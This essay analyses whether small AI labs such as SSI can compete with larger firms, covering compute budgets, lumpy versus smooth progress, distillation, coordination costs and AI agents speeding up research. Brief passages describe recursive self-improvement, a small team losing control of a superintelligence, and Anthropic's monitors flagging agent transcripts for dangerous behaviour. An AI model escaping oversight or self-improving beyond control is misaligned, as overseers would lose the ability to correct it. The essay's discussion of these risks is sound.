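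The straight shot was also always somewhat less abrupt than its name suggests. Sutskever says SSI would release a superintelligence gradually in any case, and that the choice is what to release first. He compares the superintelligence to a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. It would pick up such skills by trial and error after release.

On that picture, a lab can stay small while it looks for the learning method but will find it hard to stay small afterwards. The lab would need employers willing to train its system, and someone would have to deal with the system's mistakes in hospitals and offices. SSI could leave that work to partners, but then they would have the customer relationships and much of the experience of using the system. To do the work itself, SSI would have to build a large company quickly.

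None of this had changed SSI's official plan by the time of the Nvidia deal. The announcement still presented the company as a straight-shot lab with a single product.

### Whether SSI is still small

Between September 2024 and the summer of 2026, SSI's staff grew from ten to about fifty, while the money it had raised grew from $1 billion to about $8 billion. Anthropic's staff grew by a similar percentage over the 21 months to September 2026, but that meant adding more than four thousand people, compared with about forty at SSI.

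SSI now plans to have ten times the compute, but nothing suggests that it wants 500 employees. It is using capital to grow while trying to keep the research group small enough for everyone to work on the same problem.

How long SSI can do this depends on how much it spent on compute before the deal, which it has not published. If it spent, for example, $300 million a year, ten times the compute would cost $3 billion a year at the same prices, and Nvidia's $5 billion would last about twenty months. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so the money might last longer. Even so, SSI would have to raise more or start selling something long before the end of Sutskever's 5-to-20-year range.

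SSI's ability to "scale in peace" therefore depends on its investors' patience. If the reported figures are right, more than 60 per cent of its money has come from a single investor, which also supplies its hardware. Globes reports estimates that some investors are pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. It names none of them, but the pressure would not be surprising. SSI doesn't have to satisfy customers or meet quarterly targets, but it still has to persuade investors to fund it every year or two.

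### Whether a few insights could be enough

Even if an idea is missing, finding it might not help a small lab much, depending on how "lumpy" progress is. Progress is lumpy if a few discoveries account for most of it, and smooth if it consists of thousands of small improvements. Hanson's and Christiano's argument for large developers relies on smooth progress. Three other people have argued that a small group could get most of the way to transformative AI, and each has a different kind of lump in mind.

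Eliezer Yudkowsky made the case in his 2008 debate with Hanson, starting from the difference between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's but has much the same parts, and evolution produced it by the same slow process. Yet only humans built a civilisation. Yudkowsky concluded that a fairly modest change in the design of a mind can have enormous effects.

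He then argued that AI could create a feedback loop. Humans have never been able to redesign their own brains, but an AI could improve its own program, and the improved version could make further improvements. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built up layer by layer in Chicago in 1942. The reaction died away while each splitting atom set off fewer than one other on average, but grew by itself once the average rose slightly above one. In the same way, a team might make steady, unimpressive progress until its system was just good enough at AI research to keep improving itself.

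Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on there being a threshold beyond which improvements lead to further improvements without sharply diminishing returns, not on any single discovery being large. A small team could cross that threshold first, and its lead would then grow too fast for anyone to catch up.

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* answers the chimpanzee argument well. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build machines, so it left easy gains in those abilities untouched until humans evolved. AI developers constantly look for useful abilities, so they should find such gains as they become available. Humans also benefit from language and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, so it is unclear how much of their success comes from the design of the individual brain. Neither point refutes the feedback argument, but large developers are now trying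 to automate AI research too, and if a threshold exists, they may well reach it first.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how brain-like AI might work and how to make it safe, updated Yudkowsky's view in "Foom and Doom 1" (2025). He doubts that large language models will lead to superintelligence and expects it to come from an undiscovered method that is closer to how the human brain learns. His main evidence is that people invented farming, mathematics and computers without an earlier civilisation to copy. Evolution could not have prepared their brains for each of these, so he infers that the brain has a powerful and fairly simple general method of learning.

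Byrnes thinks that once a system of this kind did anything impressive, its developers might need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence. Fifty people would finish 30 person-years of work in about seven months if they could divide it evenly, which is optimistic. He also expects the training to need very little compute by current standards.

His explanation for the short gap is an argument against the revenue loop. Language models became useful while they were still weak because they imitate human writing, which already contains a great deal of knowledge. A system that has to work things out for itself is of little use until it is very good at it. Developers would have almost nothing to sell until the system was close to human level, and by then it would be close to superintelligence too. On this view, a company can grow first by selling language models, but that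 may not bring it any closer to the method that matters.

This is the lumpiest of the three pictures, and it rests on three strong assumptions: the undiscovered method exists, people will find it before language models reach the same goal, and a small group will find it before a large one does. An obvious objection is that with so much money at stake, somebody should have found it already. Byrnes grants that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in valuable technologies, but replies that they do happen, and that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases.

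John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games Doom and Quake, predicted in a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that the code for AGI would run to tens of thousands of lines, compared with millions for a web browser or an operating system. One person could conceivably write tens of thousands of lines. He also thought that only a handful of important insights were missing and that each would be simple once somebody had found it. That year he founded a small company, Keen Technologies, to look for them.

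Carmack is probably right about the length of the code. The researcher Andrej Karpathy has published a program, with a core of about 600 lines, that can train a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Most of the information in a trained model comes from its data and is stored in numbers that the computer sets during training, so nobody has to write it by hand.

But a short program can be hard to find. Researchers may have to try thousands of alternatives before they know which few lines work, and even a short program can need an enormous computer to run. Carmack assumes that a handful of insights remain and that a small group can recognise them without very large experiments. If the first assumption is true and the second is false, one person could write the code for AGI, but only a company with billions of dollars could discover what that code should be.

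SSI's plan makes most sense if the truth is somewhere between these views, so that a new idea is necessary and the idea then needs a lot of compute, though less than the largest firms have. If progress is smooth, OpenAI and Anthropic will probably win. If it is as lumpy as Byrnes expects, compute hardly matters, and SSI's $8 billion gives it little advantage over a few clever people with a much smaller budget.

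Yudkowsky and Byrnes think a small team that suddenly built a superintelligence would probably lose control of it, with disastrous results, so they see the possibility as a reason for alarm and don't recommend that anyone try. Of the three, only Carmack treats it as a good reason to start a company.

### Small labs with other technical bets

SSI has not explained its missing idea in detail. Two other neolabs have said more about theirs, and in both cases the idea helps explain why the lab is small.

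Flapping Airplanes, which launched in January 2026, is betting that new training methods can produce capable models from far less data than current ones need. A lab with this aim can do much of its early research on small data sets, because it wants to test how well models learn from little data. It therefore doesn't need a large organisation to collect and label data, and it can try strange ideas even though most will fail. Success would matter most in fields such as robotics, where good data is scarce.

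If Flapping Airplanes develops a method that learns a lot from little data, the method might learn even more from the large datasets that Google and OpenAI have. Flapping Airplanes would then have to keep the method secret or turn it into something valuable before those companies caught up.

Ineffable Intelligence is betting that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, can discover things no human has written down. Its founder, David Silver, has already done this in one narrow field. In 2017 he led the team at Google's DeepMind that built AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules of Go and learned by playing against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as support for his side of the 2008 debate, since one fairly simple program had surpassed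 centuries of human knowledge of Go.

Go is unusually easy to learn this way because it has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can simulate millions of games perfectly. Medicine and company management have none of these advantages, so Ineffable will need either good simulations or slow experience in the real world. Its approach reduces the need for people more than the need for compute. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it played nearly five million games against itself in those three days, on Google's specialised chips.

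## Whether better ideas can make up for less compute

SSI, Flapping Airplanes and Ineffable Intelligence all hope that a better method will take them further than more chips will take the largest firms. Whether it does depends on how much less compute they really have for research than those firms, and on how much of that shortfall one idea can make up for before other developers copy it.

### The gap in research compute

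Sutskever thinks SSI's research budget goes further than it seems, because large firms spend heavily on inference and sales and divide their research among many projects. SSI had raised $3 billion when he said this in November 2025. Patel replied in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, according to public estimates.

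Both men could be right. Suppose SSI spends its $3 billion on compute evenly over three years, or $1 billion a year, which is a fifth or a sixth of OpenAI's figure. If OpenAI divides its research equally among five programmes, each gets $1–1.2 billion, and SSI can match any one of them. This is only an illustration, because SSI also has to pay its staff, and OpenAI doesn't publish how many programmes it runs.

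Patel's figure was probably a year out of date. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, plus $1.8 billion on inference. It used documents that OpenAI had shown investors that September, so the last quarter was a projection. Epoch AI's later estimate implies that OpenAI's total compute budget for 2025 was about $17 billion. Sacra, which profiles companies for investors, puts inference that year at $8.4 billion, which leaves about $8 billion for research and training. TechSpot reports that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's research and development spending went to Microsoft, presumably mostly for computing. So at the time of the interview, OpenAI was probably spending 8 to 11 times SSI's hypothetical $1 billion.

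Sutskever was right that inference had become expensive. It accounted for about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. OpenAI also spent nearly $6 billion on sales and marketing in 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). But its budget grew so fast that its research compute still grew.

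The table repeats the calculation with later figures. SSI has now raised about $8 billion, or $2.7 billion a year over three years. The first Anthropic row is double Tom's Hardware's estimate of Anthropic's research and internal compute in the first half of 2026. The second is two-thirds of Anthropic's larger compute bill for the third quarter, scaled up to a year, which assumes that research kept its two-thirds share. The last row is the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026, minus the $14.1 billion that Sacra projects for inference.

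| Comparison | SSI, per year | Larger firm's research compute, per year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Patel's figure | $1 billion | $5–6 billion | 5 to 6 times |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $1 billion | $8–11 billion | 8 to 11 times |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $2.7 billion | about $12 billion | 4 times |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $2.7 billion | about $26 billion | 10 times |
| OpenAI, 2026 commitment | $2.7 billion | about $36 billion | 13 times |

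If the larger firm split its compute equally among about ten research programmes, each would have as much as SSI's single programme. Ten is not absurd for a company that works on text, images, video, coding agents and safety. The comparison still makes SSI look better off than it is, because SSI would have no money left after three years. But it also overstates Anthropic's research compute, because Anthropic's figure includes its staff's everyday use of Claude.

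Before its listing, Anthropic had raised about 18 times as much money as SSI has raised in total, counting Nvidia's July investment, so Sutskever is right that the gap in research compute is smaller than the gap in funding. Serving customers explains only a small part of this difference, since customers and free users took at most a third of Anthropic's compute. The main reason is that Anthropic had spent very little of its investors' money, and the gap in research compute widens as it starts to spend the rest.

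A large firm can also stop dividing its research among many projects. If OpenAI came to believe in an idea, it could match SSI's entire budget with less than a tenth of its own research compute. SSI's advantage therefore lasts only until the large firms recognize that its idea is right.

### How much compute a new idea needs

Sutskever also argues that a lab can prove that a different idea works without the largest computer. He told Patel that AlexNet used two graphics chips and that the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, used 8 to 64. He estimates that 64 chips from that period equal about two current ones. He added that OpenAI's o1 was arguably not the most compute-heavy project of its day.

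If those counts are right, SSI could afford experiments of that size many times over, but the counts leave out failed attempts. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much three developers spent on the runs that produced their released models. They used stock-market filings for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai and press reports for OpenAI, then converted the computation behind each model into dollars at assumed chip prices. Final runs took about 10 per cent of research and development compute at OpenAI, 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax. If the inventors of the transformer divided their compute similarly, the whole search took several times as much compute as the published experiments, which would still be a small expense for SSI.

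Patel raised a harder question: if SSI has 50 ideas, how will it know which one is the next transformer? He pointed out that the transformer did not become famous at once. Other researchers adopted it and built on it because it kept working as compute increased. Sutskever agreed with the history, but said SSI had enough compute to convince itself and everyone else that its approach was correct. Eight months later SSI declared its research worth scaling and arranged for ten times as much compute. So SSI did find its small experiments convincing, and the larger ones will test whether it was right to.

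### Ideas that pay off mainly at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the best reason to doubt the results of small experiments. It measures an improvement by how much compute it saves, so a new method that matches the old one with a tenth of the compute is a tenfold gain. Most earlier work treated each gain as fixed, but this paper lets it depend on the size of the training run.

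The researchers began with a small modern transformer and undid its improvements one at a time, for example by restoring an older way of encoding each word's position. Most of these improvements gave less than a twofold gain, and the gains overlapped. Multiplying them all together, along with the gain from replacing the older LSTM design with the transformer, would predict a 21.7-fold improvement, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold.

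Next they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Their curves, extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, imply a 352-fold gain in compute efficiency from LSTMs to early transformers.

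This changes estimates of how much the transformer contributed to progress. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) credited it with about 20 per cent of the gains from better algorithms over nine years. Gundlach and colleagues credited it with 72 per cent of the gains they can account for at 2023 compute budgets. Both percentages use a logarithmic scale, on which a hundredfold gain counts as twice a tenfold one.

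This may give some support to Sutskever's view, because it suggests that progress is uneven. One design change mattered more than all the small refinements together, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may also depend on new designs. But the biggest users of compute got most of the benefit. For very small models, better algorithms since 2012 may have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that ten years of better hardware would bring under Moore's law.

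A lab with little compute can also miss a great idea, because a method that will eventually save 99 per cent of the compute may look like a minor improvement, or even a step backwards, in a small test. The remedy is to test at several sizes and compare how fast the results improve, as Gundlach and colleagues did with models that a university could afford. But they knew in advance which design had won, while a lab with 50 unproven ideas doesn't. A small error in the slope of its curve becomes an enormous error when researchers extend the curve to a frontier training run.

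Their own estimate has this weakness too. They admit that they might have found better LSTM settings with more tuning, and their experiments don't cover reasoning models or reinforcement learning. The 352-fold figure could easily be far off. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much more reliable, since they saw it within the range they tested.

### Three ways to close a tenfold gap

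Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether "compute-poor" labs, which have about a tenth of the leaders' compute, can compete with the leaders. It focuses mainly on Chinese companies and developers of open models. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A compute-poor lab can look for better methods itself, copy other developers' methods, or train on the outputs of their models. Each of these closes the gap only if it helps compute-poor labs more than it helps the leaders.

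A shortage of compute gives a lab some reason to innovate, because it has to look for savings and its failed experiments waste less money than they would at frontier scale. DeepSeek, for example, developed GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. But richer labs can run more experiments and hire more of the best people. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Between them, OpenAI and Google also produced modern language models and reasoning models. Epoch AI concludes that richer labs probably have the advantage in innovation.

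The record of past inventions is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI and Google had more good researchers than other organisations as well as more compute. Epoch AI concedes that the inventors may not have needed much compute. Someone who thinks SSI has unusually good researchers could accept the whole record and still expect SSI to do better than its compute would suggest.

Other developers can copy a new method quickly. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, possibly with about half the training compute. RoseTTAFold scored 80 on a standard accuracy test, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. Several labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some using several times less compute. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced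 the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

Even so, Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold gap. A lab that learns a secret on the day of a release still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Large firms also copy small ones. If copying saved followers much experimentation, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs. Denain and Wu found this pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, and MiniMax's share falls to about the level of the others if they exclude its video models. They call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies.

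Epoch AI thinks distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps most. DeepSeek used its R1 reasoning model to train smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba. To reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions, these needed several times less initial training compute than ordinary models, and on competition mathematics they needed more than a hundred times less. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) to train them. Epoch AI roughly estimates from Anthropic's accusations against MiniMax that the company may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

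These savings shrink when a model has to be good at many things. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 73 per cent on a hard mathematics contest, close to R1's 80 per cent, but one with 1.5 billion scored 29 per cent. Distilled models also tend to know fewer facts, and other developers can't distil a model that its developer keeps private. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it, but says its evidence is patchy.

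A lab can't overtake a rival by imitating it, so copying and distillation do little to help a developer build superintelligence first. SSI could use them to bring its models' ordinary abilities up to date cheaply while it works on something new. But it would have to rely on its own ideas for the new work, and Epoch AI thinks the poorer lab has no advantage there.

### What DeepSeek achieved

People who think better ideas can make up for less compute often point to DeepSeek. In early 2025, its R1 model came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests and caused technology shares to fall sharply. In *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, Murray repeats the usual comparison that R1 cost about $6 million to train, while GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI hundreds of millions.

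The $6 million is the estimated price of the final training run for the model on which DeepSeek built R1. It leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and chip purchases. If final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, the compute behind R1 cost between $26 million and $63 million. That would still be very cheap, but several times the $6 million estimate.

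Comparing training compute avoids the problem of prices. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and speculates that o1 took ten times as many. If that guess is roughly right, DeepSeek made up for a tenfold gap in training compute, at least on some tests.

However, DeepSeek did this after OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models worked, so it had a known target. Anthropic also later accused it of distilling from Claude. DeepSeek also published its methods, so richer labs could apply them to larger models.

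DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals did not overtake the American firms. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that their distance from the frontier had stayed fairly steady, probably because the compute gap had too. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, suspected that the distance was growing. DeepSeek is good evidence that clever engineers can follow closely on a small budget, but it is much weaker evidence about whether SSI can achieve its goal of building something nobody has built yet.

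### Why catching up later is not arriving first

Small developers might also gain if extra compute eventually stops helping the large ones. Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argue this in the working paper *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, which MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026) summarises. They simulate two developers that each start with a training budget of $1,000. One multiplies its budget by 3.6 every year and the other keeps its budget at $1,000, while both benefit from better chips and algorithms.

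The result follows from diminishing returns. Language models improve with compute roughly according to this formula:

loss = floor + a × C^(−α)

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, C is effective compute, and a is a constant. No amount of compute gets the loss below the floor. Because α is small, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before. The leader pulls ahead at first, but the poorer developer closes in once the leader has little left to gain. Murray reports that the gap between them peaks after roughly five years.

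A simplified version of the calculation gives the same answer. If hardware doubles in power every two years and better algorithms double effective compute every eight months, a fixed budget buys four times as much effective compute each year as the year before. The leader's budget is also growing, so it can buy about 14 times as much each year. If α is 0.1, close to what Gundlach and colleagues measured for transformers, the gap peaks after five years, when the leader is spending about 600 times as much as its rival.

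But a developer can fall further behind in time even as the gap in loss narrows. In the same calculation, the developer with the fixed budget needs ten years to reach the level that the leader reached in just over five. After twenty years, it is nearly ten years behind. The delay may not matter to customers if the older level is good enough for what they want, but it would matter a great deal to a lab that hopes to decide how the first superintelligence behaves, because someone else would have built it years before.

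A lab that always had a tenth of the leader's compute would do much better, staying about ten months behind. That is close enough for one good idea to be decisive, unless the leader's systems start speeding up the leader's own research during those ten months.

The simulation also assumes that better algorithms help everyone equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson co-wrote, casts doubt on this. If the largest gains appear only in large training runs, a developer with $1,000 falls further behind than the simulation predicts and may not catch up as soon. The three also warn that their model may fail in two cases, which cover much of what people expect of transformative AI. The first is if AI systems learn from material that other AIs generate and go beyond imitating people. The second is if they compete directly with one another, as in cyber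 defence, where a slightly better system might win nearly every time.

### What kind of breakthrough would be enough

A lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute can overtake them only with an idea that makes its compute more than ten times as effective at the scale it can afford, and few ideas have done that. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute. A small lab that was the only one to discover it would have roughly caught up with the leaders. The transformer was worth far more than tenfold at 2023 compute budgets, but only about eightfold in a small-scale test.

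The best idea for a small lab would therefore be one that helps most when compute or data is scarce. Sutskever's goal of a system that learns from a few examples, as people do, could be such an idea. According to The Decoder, he says SSI is studying "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions".

World models, which learn to predict how an environment will respond to an action, look less suitable for a small lab. The AI news site Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes start-ups that build them. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has one that raised over $1 billion. These models probably need far more data than they have now, and some companies pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry to help supply it. Google and Meta are working on world models too, so a small lab would again be competing with much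 richer firms.

Neurosymbolic AI, which joins a language model to explicit concepts and rules, might need less money. Unreasonable Labs has raised $13.5 million to pursue it. In an early demonstration, the company's system suggested a lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing for a sheet that had to be strong, light and flexible. Claude produced something similar when Transformer's writer and editor gave it the same problem, so the demonstration doesn't show that the new approach adds anything.

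The large firms are also considering the possibility that a big idea is missing. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that one or two are still needed. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, to study new designs. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, points out that language models might find the next method themselves, although he doesn't expect this soon.

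If a small lab does take the lead with a new method, rivals will probably catch up soon after they learn of it. Going by AlphaFold 2 and o1, they would need between a few weeks and seven months to work out a similar method, then perhaps three more months to train a large model with it. An idea that depends on unusual data or years of know-how could take longer to copy. A lab can also delay when rivals start by releasing nothing, since they then have no outputs to distil and no proof that the method works. But researchers talk and change jobs, so the method could still leak, and SSI has already shown its work to Nvidia, which supplies most of the industry.

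The lab would need a large computer during that lead. Plenty of capacity exists outside the top firms. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. But Anthropic orders its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, which is longer than rivals would probably need to copy a breakthrough. A lab that announced its discovery before ordering chips would give companies that already had them the chance to use the idea first. SSI arranged for its tenfold increase in compute before publishing anything.

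## Whether a few people with AI agents can do the work of thousands

A lab with a good idea and enough chips still needs people to develop the idea, and Anthropic has about a hundred times as many staff as SSI. Defenders of small labs reply that fifty people lose less time to coordination than five thousand do. They also argue that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a code editor, can now do much of the work that large firms hire engineers to do.

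### What coordination costs

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, used this formula in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to help explain why adding programmers to a late project can make it later. Fifty people form 1,225 pairs, and 5,000 people form about 12.5 million. If everyone in a firm of 5,000 had to keep up with everyone else, they would have no time for other work.

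Real firms avoid most of this coordination work by dividing into teams. Suppose 5,000 people work in 100 teams of 50, and only the team leaders deal with other teams. That leaves 122,500 pairs within teams and 4,950 between leaders, together about 1 per cent of the original total. The average person then keeps up with about as many colleagues as someone in a fifty-person lab.

Large firms still have trouble with problems that cross teams. Training a new kind of model is harder to divide among teams than customer support or sales, because a change to the data can alter which network design works best, and a change to either can disrupt the software that runs the chips. In a large firm, the person who notices the problem may be three managers away from the person who can fix it. A small lab therefore has a real advantage on a single hard problem, though a much smaller one than the formula suggests.

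### Whether small teams have better ideas

The best-known evidence that small groups do a different kind of research is *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), which Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans published in *Nature*. They studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014, and scored each one by how later work cited it:

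D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. A paper scores close to 1 if later researchers cite it and stop citing its references. Wu, Wang and Evans call this disruption. A paper scores close to −1 if later researchers cite both, which suggests that it developed an existing idea.

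As teams grew from one member to 50, their papers fell by 70 percentiles on this measure, their software by 50 and their patents by 30. The decline also held when the same scientists worked in teams of different sizes, so it doesn't just reflect who prefers to work alone. However, large teams' papers were more likely to be among the most cited.

The index has since drawn serious criticism. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, pointed out that papers with longer reference lists tend to score lower, because later work is more likely to cite something on the list. In their analysis, the effect of team size was very small and turned positive at about eight authors. Most papers also score near zero, so a tiny change in score can move a paper many percentiles. The original result probably overstates how much team size matters.

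Even if the study's finding is right, it is weak evidence about companies. A team in this study is the list of authors on one paper, and such a team can work inside a large company, as the eight people who wrote the transformer paper did at Google. The study gives SSI a reason to keep its research groups small, but Google can do that too. A straight shot also needs more than disruption. SSI now has to scale its idea up, which seems much more like the development work in which large teams did well.

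### How much research agents can do

Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Leads" is the fourth of five levels on Epoch AI's scale of AI involvement, and means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic had not reached the fifth level, where the AI works without human involvement, in any area it measured. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, or nearly six for each employee.

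Anthropic calculated these figures itself. It admits that there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI-generated work is risky (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*).

OpenAI made a similar claim in September in *Research acceleration* (2026), saying it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities. Individuals using agents have also done work that used to take a team. One engineer, for example, ported Bun, a large program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. Porting suits agents unusually well, though, because the old program already defines what the new one should do.

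The best evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its main conclusion, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate, also very uncertain, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

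The doubling could be an overestimate, because the index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge for themselves.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls, those with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest at its old speed, the company would work only twice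 as fast.

### The work that still needs people

Other evidence suggests that agents are much better at engineering than at deciding what counts as a good result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, but OpenAI's own figures support the same conclusion. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the company's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention.

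If agents take over engineering work while good judgement about which problems matter stays scarce, a lab of fifty well-chosen people will be at less of a disadvantage against a large firm. Thousands of the large firm's employees do engineering that agents can take over, while SSI's investors are paying for Sutskever's judgement.

A lab of fifty people still has to do all the work that its AI agents can't. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more AI research, and greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. A lab with few staff depends mainly on capability. Suppose 10 per cent of research work needs a person, and doing more of the other work can't make up for it. Fifty people can then support the work of 500 researchers, however many agents they run. To do the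 work of 5,000, they would need the human share to fall to 1 per cent.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. People in such a company could be doing only 1 or 0.1 per cent of the work. Anthropic is probably far from that, since a person still supervises even the quarter of its research that Claude leads. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

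Such gains are hard to interpret. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company merges and that its engineers ship eight times as much code as before. Thomas Kwa of METR discussed the eightfold figure on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter calculated that even instant coding would only double output if coding took half of an engineer's time and each piece of code still needed as much other work as before. An eightfold rise therefore means that one of these assumptions is wrong or that much of the extra code is not very useful, and probably both are true to some extent.

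Monitoring agents takes relatively little human time. Anthropic's automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people. Fifty people could handle that many cases. But the monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so somebody still has to decide whether 30,000 agents are doing worthwhile work.

### Why agents don't cancel a lack of compute

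A lab that wants more AI labour also has to pay for inference compute to run the agents and more compute to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experiment compute, inference compute and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks, alongside human labour and data. A small lab with plenty of agents could still run short of any of the three kinds of compute.

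Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much output a firm gets from its inputs. A simple one for research is:

output = (½K^p + ½L^p)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

K is research compute and L is research labour, from either people or agents. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, so researchers can manage with far fewer experiments by choosing them more carefully. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers can soon do little except wait for compute.

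The table compares a small lab that has 50 researchers with a large firm that has 5,000 researchers and ten times the research compute, which is in line with the gap between SSI and the leaders. Research compute (K) and labour (L) are measured in multiples of what the small lab starts with, so the small lab starts with K = 1 and L = 1, and the large firm with K = 10 and L = 100. Both then get the same agents, and each unit of research compute comes with enough separate inference capacity for agents to do the work of another 4,950 researchers. This gives the small lab the labour of 5,000 people and the large firm the labour of 54,500. In the last row, the large firm also keeps a better model to itself, one that does twice as much work per chip.

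| Situation | Substitutes (σ = 2): small lab | Large firm | Gap | Complements (σ = 0.5): small lab | Large firm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 1 | 43 | 43 times | 1 | 18 | 18 times |
| Both have the same agents | 30 | 327 | 11 times | 2 | 20 | 10 times |
| Large firm has better agents | 30 | 595 | 20 times | 2 | 20 | 10 times |

If the inputs are substitutes, fifty people with agents produce about 70 per cent of what five thousand people produce without them. If the inputs are complements, the fifty people produce 11 per cent, because multiplying the small lab's labour by a hundred only doubles its output.

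Agents help the small lab catch up in both cases because they nearly eliminate the large firm's advantage in headcount, but the tenfold gap in compute remains. The numbers are only illustrative. They are based on counting all 5,000 employees as researchers and leaving out the effort of coordination. They are also based on the assumption that agents can do everything a researcher does, which makes the small lab look better than it should.

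### Whether the data show substitutes or complements

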